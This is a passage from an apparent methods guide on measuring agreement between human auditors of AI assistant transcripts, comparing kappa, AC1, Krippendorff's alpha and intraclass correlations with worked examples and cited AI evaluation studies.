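In the first audit, positive and negative agreement are both 0.80. In the second, positive agreement is 10/30 = 0.33 and negative agreement is 150/170 = 0.88, so when one auditor flags a transcript, the other also flags it only a third of the time.

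Neither figure corrects for chance. Two auditors who each flagged 15% of transcripts at random would have an expected positive agreement of about 0.15 and negative agreement of about 0.85. So Ana and Ben's agreement was somewhat better than chance on violations but, at 0.88, barely better than chance on clean transcripts.

| Measure | What it answers | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
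| Raw agreement | How often do the auditors give the same verdict? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do they exceed unrelated auditors with the same rates of "yes"? | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| AC1 | How often would they agree without lucky matches, if guessing is rarer when one label dominates? | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Positive agreement | If one flags a transcript, how often does the other? | 0.80 | 0.33 |
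| Negative agreement | If one passes a transcript, how often does the other? | 0.80 | 0.88 |

An audit report should print the two-by-two table. A reader can calculate every measure above from its four numbers, but can't recover those numbers from kappa or AC1 alone. The table also shows whether one auditor flags more than the other, which matters if the company is comparing a violation rate with a limit. For a larger panel, the report can give the number of transcripts with each count of "yes" votes, as in the three-auditor example, and each auditor's total. If the team wants one figure to go with the table when violations are rare, positive agreement is the most direct, with kappa beside it to allow for chance.

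Calculating several measures takes no extra work, because the R package irrCAC computes raw agreement, kappa and AC1 from a single table.

### When an auditor never varies

Suppose Ben passes all 100 transcripts and Ana flags 8. They agree on the other 92. The agreement expected by chance is also 92%, because Ben would agree with Ana on 92 transcripts whichever 8 she flagged. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.

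Kappa can be zero whether auditors agree often or seldom. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers from medical chatbots. Two of the judges, Llama and OLMo, had a kappa of 0.000 on whether an answer suggested a test or a specialist, and also on whether it recommended managing the problem at home. They agreed on 97.6% of the verdicts about tests and specialists, where nearly every verdict was "no", and on 31.1% of those about home management, where Llama answered "yes" almost every time and OLMo was stricter.

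If both auditors pass every transcript, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Positive agreement is also undefined because neither auditor flagged anything, but AC1 is 1.

A team should check what its software returns when kappa is undefined. In Python, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* returns "nan" (not a number) and a warning by default, though since version 1.9 users can choose a replacement value between −1 and 1. This choice matters if the team averages kappa over several criteria. With four kappas of 0.50 and one undefined, the average is 0.50 if the team leaves out the undefined one, 0.40 if it counts as 0, and 0.60 if it counts as 1. It is better to leave it out and state that neither auditor found a violation on that criterion. That result is some evidence that violations are rare, but it can't show whether the auditors would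 recognise the same ones. The team needs an enriched sample to find out.

### Skewed labels in recent AI evaluations

In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the point at issue. On one of the two datasets, all three agreed on 8 of their 10 shared citations, giving a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07 and an AC1 of 0.85. These figures are possible only if 28 of the 30 verdicts were the same and the other two were lone dissents on different citations, so no two analysts gave the rarer verdict on the same citation. The paper's reason for preferring AC1 is that kappa is unstable when labels are unbalanced, but the bigger problem is that the 10 citations barely tested whether the analysts could tell citations that supported the point from those that did not. On the other dataset, the analysts were unanimous on 9 of 10 citations and AC1 was 0.88, which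 implies a more even mix of labels and a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85.

Cohen's kappa is typically just below zero when each rater uses the rarer label a few times and the raters hardly ever use it on the same items. If one auditor flagged one of 100 transcripts and another flagged two different ones, they would agree on 97 transcripts, but kappa would be −0.01.

Verdicts are almost always skewed when people check work that is mostly right. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents doing research. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but most annotations were correct and kappa was low. The fewer errors the model makes, the less we can learn from such a check about whether the experts would notice the same ones.

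The researchers also reported PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. For two categories, it is 2 × Po − 1, which is raw agreement on another scale, and it equals 0.60 in both of Ana and Ben's audits. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests language models for bias in economic advice to Indian users, reports PABAK without Cohen's kappa for a check of its translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The validators approved nearly all the translations, and the paper gives their agreement the top label on the verbal scale used for kappa. But on a yes-or-no question, two validators who each approved 95% of translations at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Their PABAK would be 0.81, which has the same label.

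*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also omits kappa because the labels are skewed, and relies on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. All three can be high even when the raters have never agreed on a rare case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) handles this better by reporting raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) does the same. It compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases, and found 95.1% agreement. About 96% of failures on each side were at the first stage, so unrelated labels would have matched about 93% of the time. Kappa was 0.29, which the paper calls the more honest figure.

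Skewed labels can also be used to excuse low agreement. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, asked people to compare ordinary chatbot answers with answers that a prompt had pushed towards manipulation. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was near zero for the single-choice questions. The researchers attribute this largely to skew, since raters picked the pushed answer as the more manipulative 72% of the time. But pairs of raters agreed only 59% of the time, and raters choosing independently at that same 72% rate would have agreed 60% of the time. The ratings support the claim that the pushed answers were more manipulative in general, but they provide almost no evidence that the raters agreed on which pairs were exceptions.

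## Measuring agreement on graded scores

The health assistant's auditors also rated harm from 1 to 5. The team could calculate Cohen's kappa for these scores, but it treats a 1 against a 2 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation all account for how far apart two scores are. They can still give very different values for the same scores, mainly because they differ in how they treat an auditor who is always stricter than the others.

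### Weighted kappa

Cohen published a weighted version of kappa in 1968. It gives each disagreement between two auditors a penalty that grows with the distance between their scores.

κw = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is the distance in points between the two auditors' scores with linear weights, or the square of that distance with quadratic weights. To find the penalty expected by chance, the team pairs every score from one auditor with every score from the other, regardless of transcript, and averages the penalties.

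In the table of harm scores for six transcripts, Ana and Ben gave the same score four times and were one point apart twice. The average squared distance between their scores for the same transcript is 2/6 = 0.33. Over all 36 pairings of Ana's scores with Ben's, it is 2.44, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33/2.44 = 0.86. With linear weights it is 0.73, and plain kappa is 0.54. All three figures describe the same twelve scores, so a weighted kappa means little unless the report states the weights. Quadratic weights are convenient because the result also estimates the intraclass correlation, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* points out.

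Weighted kappa can show which member of a panel scores differently from the rest. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user sliding into psychosis. Four psychology students rated each reply from 1 (the chatbot takes the user's claims at face value) to 4 (it consistently treats them as a clinical problem). Three agreed with each other at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.91 to 0.95. The fourth agreed with them at only about 0.69 and gave higher scores, averaging 2.47, while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21.

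The severity offset that Sterna and colleagues describe is too small to explain this fully. Because the scores covered the full scale, a steady gap of 0.26 to 0.38 points would lower weighted kappa by only about 0.05. The fourth student must also have placed some replies at different stages, and subtracting a constant wouldn't correct that.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of auditors. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

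α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, the average squared distance between scores that different auditors gave the same transcript. De is the expected disagreement, the average squared distance between any two scores in the pool, regardless of transcript or auditor. Alpha is 1 if the auditors always agree and 0 if their scores for the same transcript are as far apart as scores drawn at random. It is negative if they are further apart than that, which Krippendorff attributes to sampling error or systematic disagreement.

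The team has to choose how to measure distance.

| Version | Squared distance between scores c and k | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they are equal, otherwise 1 | Labels with no order |
| Ordinal | (half the scores equal to c + all scores between c and k + half the scores equal to k)² | Ranked levels with steps of unknown size |
| Interval | (c − k)² | Scales with equal steps |

On yes-or-no verdicts, nominal alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Both are 0.32 for the three auditors in the second audit.

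For example, in the ordinal version, suppose the pool has ten scores: one 1, three 2s, two 3s, three 4s and one 5. The distance between 1 and 2 is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which gives 4 when squared. The distance between 2 and 4 is 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 5, which gives 25 when squared.

The harm scale's unequal steps favour the ordinal version, since the step from hospital treatment to death is much larger than the step from no harm to passing discomfort. But the ordinal distance between two scores depends on how often the auditors used each level, so it can change when the team adds transcripts. Interval distances stay fixed and are easier to check by hand. The team should choose a version before seeing the results. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) warns that researchers who want to defend a rating procedure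 could otherwise search for the coefficient that makes it look best.

### Four forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variance in the scores into three parts: T, from real differences between transcripts; S, from differences in the auditors' severity; and E, everything left over. If each auditor scores each transcript once, E combines random slips with differences in standards, and no formula can separate them.

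| Form | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1): agreement, one auditor | T / (T + S + E) | Can we take one auditor's score at face value? |
| ICC(3,1): consistency, one auditor | T / (T + E) | Can we trust how one auditor orders and spaces the transcripts? |
| ICC(2,k): agreement, mean of k auditors | T / (T + (S + E)/k) | Can we take the panel's mean score at face value? |
| ICC(3,k): consistency, mean of k auditors | T / (T + E/k) | Can we trust how the panel's mean orders and spaces the transcripts? |

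Some papers write A for agreement and C for consistency, so that ICC(2,1) becomes ICC(A,1) and ICC(3,1) becomes ICC(C,1). *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms, but several share a formula. Forms with the same formula differ in whether they treat the auditors as a sample from a larger group or as the only people of interest, which affects how far the result applies to anyone else. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters are seldom if ever the only people of interest, because another rater could nearly always take someone's place.

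#### Agreement or consistency

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on what the company will do with the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the faces with the highest and lowest average ratings, but that a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. In the running example, the company needs absolute agreement if it sends every transcript with a harm score of 4 or more to a doctor. It needs only consistency to find the ten most harmful transcripts, provided that the same auditors scored all of them.

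Both the consistency ICC and the agreement ICC are worth calculating. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation* that the two are nearly equal when no rater scores systematically higher or lower than the rest, and that a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias between raters. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) similarly uses the ICC on ratings of 1,000 conversations to separate systematic bias, which calibration can correct, from poor agreement on rank order.

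#### One auditor or the panel mean

ten Hove and colleagues base this choice on how people will use the ratings after the reliability study, not on how many raters took part in it. If three auditors score a trial set but only one will score each transcript in the real audit, the team needs the single-auditor form.

The panel form gives a higher figure because averaging reduces the auditors' individual errors. Three people rated chatbots' answers about spinal surgery in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, which reports both forms. For quality, the ICC was 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the mean of three. For relevance, it was 0.154 and 0.353. A report should name the form, because a reader who saw only "ICC = 0.77" couldn't tell which it was.

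### Auditors who always differ by two points

Two more auditors, A and B, score five transcripts.

| Transcript | Auditor A | Auditor B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A's score is always B's plus 2, so the correlation between them is exactly 1.

To calculate the ICC, the team first needs three mean squares, whose formulas appear in *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*. With two auditors and five transcripts, they are:

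- Between transcripts: 2 × [(2 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² + (4 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² + (3 − 3)²] / 4 = 1
- Between auditors: 5 × [(4 − 3)² + (2 − 3)²] / 1 = 10
- Error: 0, because the transcript and the auditor together predict every score exactly

The variances follow from these. T is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5, where 2 is the number of auditors. S is (10 − 0)/5 = 2, where 5 is the number of transcripts. E is 0.

ICC(3,1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1

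ICC(2,1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 + 0) = 0.20

For interval alpha, Do is 4, because the two scores for each transcript are two points apart. The ten scores in the pool form 45 pairs, and the average squared distance across these pairs is 140/45 = 3.11.

α = 1 − 4/3.11 = −0.29

Nominal alpha is −0.18 and ordinal alpha is −0.33, so the choice of distance doesn't change the sign.

Alpha is negative because it pools the scores without regard to who gave them. Of the 45 pairs in the pool, 20 consist of two scores from the same auditor, and their average squared distance is 1. The other 25 pair a score from A with a score from B, and their average is 4.8. The observed disagreement of 4 comes only from comparing A with B, but the expected disagreement averages all 45 pairs, and the same-auditor pairs pull it below 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses only the 25 mixed pairs for its expected disagreement, so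 it is slightly positive, at 1 − 4/4.8 = 0.17.

A constant gap in severity can by itself make alpha negative, so a negative alpha does not prove that auditors rank transcripts in opposite orders. In the earlier table, Carla scored every transcript one point higher than Ana, while Dev used a different standard from Ana's and reversed her order on four of the six transcripts.

| | A and B | Ana and Carla | Ana and Dev |
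|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Consistency, ICC(3,1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Agreement, ICC(2,1) | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Interval alpha | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Average distance in points | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A and B would agree perfectly if two points were added to each of B's scores, yet they have the lowest alpha, below even Ana and Dev's. Adding a constant would not improve Ana and Dev's agreement, because their means are already equal. Ana and Carla have a much higher alpha than A and B because the gap between their scores is smaller and the transcripts they scored vary more.

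The same caution applies to the alpha of −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues found for chatbots' boundaries. They interpret it as one psychiatrist scoring low whenever another scored high, but a severity gap as large as the one in their study could produce a negative alpha without that pattern.

The low figures for A and B are correct. On the anchored harm scale, A's 4 for the second transcript means that the user could need hospital treatment, and B's 2 means discomfort that passes by itself. Someone who has to act on a single score should know how heavily it depends on who gave it. Alpha and ICC(2,1) show this dependence but not how easy it is to fix, so the team also needs ICC(3,1) and each auditor's mean.

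### When nearly every transcript gets the same score

Alpha and the ICC can also be low when auditors hardly differ. Both compare the disagreement between auditors with the variation in the scores, so when the scores barely vary, even small disagreements look large.

Suppose two auditors score 100 transcripts from a mixed set of assistants and another 100 from one very safe assistant. In each audit, they give the same score to 90 transcripts and differ by one point on the other 10. Each auditor gives the higher score on five of those 10.

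| | Mixed assistants | Safe assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the pool | 40 at each level from 1 to 5 | 190 ones and 10 twos |
| Same score | 90% | 90% |
| Average distance in points | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interval alpha | 0.98 | −0.05 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.98 | −0.05 |

Observed disagreement (Do) is 0.10 in both audits. The disagreement expected by chance (De) is 4.02 for the mixed assistants but only 0.095 for the safe one, because two of the safe assistant's scores drawn at random are usually both 1.

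The figure is low here for the same reason that kappa is low when violations are rare, and again it partly reflects real disagreement. The two auditors never gave a 2 to the same transcript, so their scores can't identify the safe assistant's worst answers. But if the company only wants to know whether harm is generally low, it matters more that the auditors never differed by more than a point.

The chatbots in the study by Sterna and colleagues show both patterns. Alpha was 0.761 over all the replies and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which moved up the scale during the conversation. Four other chatbots stayed at the lowest stage throughout, according to the panel's median ratings. The students agreed most on these four, but the alphas for them were slightly negative, so a reader who saw only the separate alphas would conclude that the students agreed least on them.

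Bentley and colleagues similarly found that their clinicians' alpha varied between dimensions of safety, which they attribute to differences in how common each rating was. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* calls the combination of low reliability and high agreement rare. It is probably more common in AI audits, where a well-behaved system can get the best score on almost every transcript.

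A very varied sample raises agreement coefficients. Artstein's raters had a high alpha on a mixture of direct and evasive replies, but an alpha near zero on the evasive ones alone. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters for a reliability study, which guards against an ICC that is low only because the items are too similar. But the items should be about as varied as the transcripts the team will score, because a more varied sample will overstate the reliability of those scores.

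#### Reporting the average distance

A report should therefore give the mean absolute difference alongside alpha or the ICC. This is the average number of points between two auditors' scores for the same transcript, listed as the average distance in the two tables above. With more than two auditors, the team averages it over every pair. It is in the units of the scale, and its formula doesn't include variation between transcripts.

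Jafari and colleagues instead report the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the scores and the panel's mean. For two auditors, it is half the mean absolute difference, so A and B have a deviation of 1 and a difference of 2. Both measures are abbreviated MAD, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the disagreement.

The mean absolute difference does not correct for chance agreement. It is zero if both auditors give every transcript a 1 without reading it, so the report should also show how often the auditors used each score.

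Comparing the auditors' means helps show whether they disagree because one is more severe. A's and B's means differ by 2 points, as much as their mean absolute difference. This can happen only if one auditor never scores below the other, so severity is the first thing to investigate. Ana and Dev have equal means despite a mean absolute difference of 1.33, so severity can't be the cause of their disagreement.

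### Missing ratings

Large audits often have missing scores because no auditor has time to score every transcript. Alpha can use whatever scores exist, as long as some transcripts have at least two. Here are the scores from Ana, Ben and Carla again, with six of the 18 missing.

| Transcript | Ana | Ben | Carla | Scores | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |
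| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | – | 2 | – | 1 | none |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps.

1. Leave out transcript 5, because a single score can't agree or disagree with anything. That leaves 11 scores.

2. Weight each remaining transcript's average squared distance by its number of scores. Do is (2×0 + 3×2 + 2×1 + 2×0 + 2×0) / 11 = 0.73.
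3. Calculate De from all the pairs that the 11 scores can form. It is 3.13.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.73/3.13 = 0.77.

With all 18 scores, alpha is 0.71. It is higher with the gaps mainly because three of the missing scores are from Carla, who scores more severely than the others. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, but the calculation doesn't correct for a pattern in which ratings are missing. If auditors skip the transcripts they find hardest, the agreement figure will be too high. The team should assign transcripts to auditors at random and record why any score is missing.

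Caban criticises a well-known study by Ouyang and colleagues for reporting raw agreement of 72% to 77% without correcting for chance. In the study, forty contractors took turns ranking language models' answers. Caban argues that Krippendorff's alpha is the right measure for rotating raters and ranked data.

A team can also calculate the ICC when some scores are missing, by estimating T, S and E with a statistical model that accepts incomplete data, but consistency then has a different meaning. When different auditors score different transcripts, severity no longer cancels out when the transcripts are compared. For this reason, ten Hove and colleagues add a share of S to the error in the consistency ICC, and the share grows as the overlap between auditors shrinks. With no overlap, the consistency and agreement ICCs are the same. If a different auditor scored each transcript, and auditors differed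 in severity as much as A and B do, the single-auditor consistency ICC would fall from 1 to 0.20.

### Choosing a statistic

For any of the graded scales below, the mean absolute difference belongs beside the coefficient.

| Scale | Auditors | Ratings | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered labels | Two | Complete | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes or no, or unordered labels | Three or more | Same number for each transcript | Fleiss' kappa |
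| Yes or no, or unordered labels | Any number | Some missing | Nominal alpha |
| Ordered levels | Two | Complete | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Ordered levels | Three or more, or two with gaps | Complete or some missing | Ordinal alpha |
| Equal steps | Two or more | Complete | ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), or the panel forms if the audit will use mean scores |
| Equal steps | Two or more | Some missing | Interval alpha, or an ICC from a model that accepts incomplete data |

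## Deciding how much agreement is enough

Suppose three auditors score the health assistant for harm and reach an alpha of 0.62. To decide whether it can rely on their scores, the company should first consider what it will do with them and how large an error it can accept. Many teams instead look the alpha up in a published scale, but most of these scales have little evidence behind them.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

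Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave kappa its best-known labels: "poor" below zero, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists used the records of 218 patients to judge how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not explain why they chose them. The counts in the paper give kappas of 0.21 for one group of patients and 0.30 for the other. Both are "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

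Others later changed the cutoffs. Gwet describes two of these later scales in AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*. On Fleiss's 1981 scale, kappa is "poor" below 0.40 and "excellent" above 0.75. Altman's 1991 scale mainly merges the "poor" and "slight" bands of the 1977 scale into one "poor" band.

Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces Krippendorff's 0.80 cut-off to a 1980 textbook, in which he remarked that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. That is a good reason to use the cut-off when correlating such variables, but it has no obvious bearing on whether an assistant is safe to release. By 2004, according to Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, Krippendorff was calling 0.800 customary and 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative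 conclusions. Users still have to choose a minimum, and ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* lists sample sizes for 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

Two sets of bands are commonly used for the ICC. One, usually credited to the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, calls values below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* uses these bands to grade agreement between four people who appraised medical guidelines, and justifies them only by "prior literature". Koo and Li suggested the other set, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9.

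In 2012, Mary McHugh proposed stricter labels for kappa: "minimal" from 0.21, "weak" from 0.40, "moderate" from 0.60, "strong" from 0.80 and "almost perfect" above 0.90. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh objected to calling 61% agreement "substantial" because an error rate of about 40% would be serious in a clinical laboratory. The concern is reasonable, but a kappa of 0.61 means about 80% agreement, not 61%, if two auditors each answer "yes" half the time. The disagreement rate isn't an error rate for each auditor either, because when two auditors give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right.

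Some clinicians accept much less. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* cites a proposal to set the minimum kappa at 0.40 because a test with modest agreement may still help a doctor decide.

### One coefficient, several verdicts

The scales give conflicting labels to the same value.

| Scale | Coefficient | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
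| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Kappa | Intermediate to good | Intermediate to good | Excellent |
| McHugh | Kappa | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Too low | Too low | Tentative conclusions only |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Fair | Good | Excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Poor | Moderate | Good |

Researchers also mix up the scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports an ICC of 0.751 and calls it good, citing Koo and Li. That label matches Koo and Li's bands, but the paper attributes a different set of bands to them, one usually credited to Cicchetti, which would make 0.751 excellent. Liu and colleagues cite McHugh for a minimum kappa of 0.60 as a standard for strong agreement, but McHugh calls 0.60 "moderate".

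A team can also get a different verdict by changing the coefficient. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of survey summaries with ratings by five language models. Claude 2.1's ratings matched the human ratings 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41 and an ordinal alpha of 0.60. The kappa is "moderate" on the 1977 scale and "weak" on McHugh's. The paper says that an alpha below 0.67 suggests low agreement. None of the five models reached 0.67 with the human ratings, yet the paper describes their results as comparable to those of human raters.

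### Why keep the conventions at all

Shared cut-offs make studies easier to compare, and they give readers who don't know the statistics a rough idea of what a coefficient means. Gwet considers them essential for communicating results to a wide audience. They also make it harder to excuse a poor result, since a team that hoped for 0.80 and got 0.45 can usually think of a reason why 0.45 is enough. Liu and colleagues used a convention well when they noted that many texts require a kappa of 0.80, chose the more lenient 0.60, and showed that their language models fell short even of that.

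But researchers don't apply the conventions consistently enough to get these benefits. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) looked at seven recent clinical studies of agreement. In four, it was unclear how the researchers had decided what counted as a good score, and the other three each used a different guideline.

The main objection to a single cut-off is that it ignores the purpose of the scores. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, and that kappa gives little information about the precision of a single observation. A single cut-off also ignores the mix of transcripts, which can change kappa, alpha and the ICC substantially even if the auditors are no more or less careful.

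Conventional cutoffs for alpha are best used to decide when a team has to defend its conclusion. If alpha is below 0.667, the team should have to show that its conclusion holds despite the disagreement. An alpha above 0.80 makes serious problems less likely, but the team should still check for them.

### Turning reliability into points on the scale

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the uncertainty of a score in points on the scale.

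SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the individual scores. About 95% of the time, one auditor's score will be within 1.96 × SEM of the average score that a very large group of similar auditors would give the same transcript.

Suppose the harm scores have an SD of 0.8 points and a single auditor's reliability is 0.27, within the range that Jafari and colleagues found for individual psychiatrists. The SEM is 0.8 × √0.73 = 0.68, so a single score is uncertain by about ±1.34 points. If an auditor gives a transcript a 3 (a problem that needs a doctor's visit), the average of all similar auditors could be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.3. That range runs from discomfort that passes without treatment to a problem that needs hospital treatment. With a reliability of 0.80, the uncertainty falls to ±0.70 and the range to 2.3–3.7.

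| Reliability of one auditor | Margin if SD is 0.8 | Margin if SD is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | ±1.34 | ±2.01 |
| 0.50 | ±1.11 | ±1.66 |
| 0.667 | ±0.90 | ±1.36 |
| 0.80 | ±0.70 | ±1.05 |
| 0.90 | ±0.50 | ±0.74 |

The team can also start from the largest error that it can accept and work back to the reliability that it needs.

Minimum reliability = 1 − (acceptable error / (1.96 × SD))²

If the company can accept an error of one point, the minimum coefficient is 0.59 when the SD is 0.8 and 0.82 when it is 1.2. If it can accept only half a point, the minimum rises to 0.90 for the smaller SD and 0.95 for the larger. More varied transcripts need a higher coefficient for the same precision because variety itself raises the coefficient. In the earlier example, the ICC was 0.98 for the mixed assistants and −0.05 for the safe assistant, but the auditors disagreed equally often and by the same amount,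 so the SEM is 0.22 points in both audits.

The SEM also depends on the form of the ICC. With ICC(2,1), the SEM is √(S + E), which includes differences in severity as well as the leftover errors. To leave severity out, the team uses ICC(3,1) and the SD of one auditor's scores, which makes the SEM √E. For auditors A and B, who always differed by two points, the SEM is 1.41 with ICC(2,1) and 0 with ICC(3,1).

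The SEM is an average, so the uncertainty may be larger for borderline transcripts and smaller for obvious ones. It also measures only how much scores would vary between auditors, so it won't show an error if all the auditors misread the same kind of answer.

#### Finding the threshold by simulation

When no simple formula fits the decision, a team can simulate auditors' mistakes. Beckler and colleagues needed people to time events in a video of someone moving blocks between two compartments. They averaged the timings of three experts to get 300 reference measurements, and created 4,900 imaginary evaluators by adding different amounts of constant and random error to those measurements. For each evaluator, they calculated alpha against the reference and the percentage error in the result. From this they knew the worst error to expect at any level of alpha, and they set their threshold according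 to the error they could accept.

The threshold turned out to be much stricter than an alpha of 0.8. When the researchers tested a new group of trained people, everyone had an alpha above 0.9, but the threshold still excluded one person whose error was too large.

An audit team could do the same with its pilot scores. It could raise one auditor's scores by half a point, or change a random tenth of the verdicts, and see how much error it takes to change the decision.

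### Which errors shrink in an average

The margins above apply to one score on one transcript. Most audits report averages over many transcripts, and averaging reduces some errors much more than others.

Suppose the SEM of 0.68 combines variation in auditors' severity, with an SD of 0.30 points, and leftover errors, with an SD of 0.61. If one auditor scores all the transcripts, the uncertainty in their average is as follows.

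| Transcripts | Margin from leftover errors | Margin from severity | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.20 | ±0.59 | ±1.34 |
| 25 | ±0.24 | ±0.59 | ±0.64 |
| 100 | ±0.12 | ±0.59 | ±0.60 |
| 400 | ±0.06 | ±0.59 | ±0.59 |

Increasing the number of transcripts from 1 to 25 more than halves the uncertainty, but increasing it from 25 to 400 hardly helps, because a strict auditor is equally strict on every transcript. Only adding auditors or correcting for their severity would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

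The effect on a comparison of two assistants depends on who scores them. If the same auditor scores 100 transcripts from each, severity cancels out, and auditor error makes the difference between the averages uncertain by ±0.17 points. If a different auditor scores each assistant, the uncertainty is ±0.85. A measured difference of 0.4 points would be clear in the first design and inconclusive in the second, even though the reliability of a single score is 0.27 in both. (Chance in which transcripts the team drew adds a little more uncertainty to each figure.)

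These figures assume that the leftover errors are independent across transcripts. Differences in standards can break that assumption. Dev, for example, scored the assistant's manner instead of the likely harm. If one of the two assistants is always brisk, Dev will score it too high every time, and adding transcripts won't correct this.

To show how much the pattern of errors matters, Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added coding errors, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. When the errors were random, the network did not learn them, even at low kappas, and it was right more often than a test against the faulty labels suggested. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing it against the same coder's labels then made it look better than it was. Where the real relationship was weak, this could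 happen even with a kappa above 0.8. A company that compares two AI systems by averaging faulty audit scores faces a similar risk. The comparison can be safer with a modest coefficient and random errors than with a high coefficient and errors that favour one system.

### A comparison that survived modest agreement

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists. In each of 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English, the AI and a human audiologist each held a text consultation with the same simulated patient. Four raters, some of whom had also held consultations, scored the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI. Two raters scored each transcript, and none scored their own. The main result was the two raters' average overall score on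 a five-point scale.

The intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), was 0.57 for a single rater and rose to 0.73 for the mean of two raters. Both values are moderate on Koo and Li's scale. The published means and spreads imply that even the mean of two raters' scores for a single consultation was uncertain by about ±0.9 points, which is too much to rank individual audiologists with confidence.

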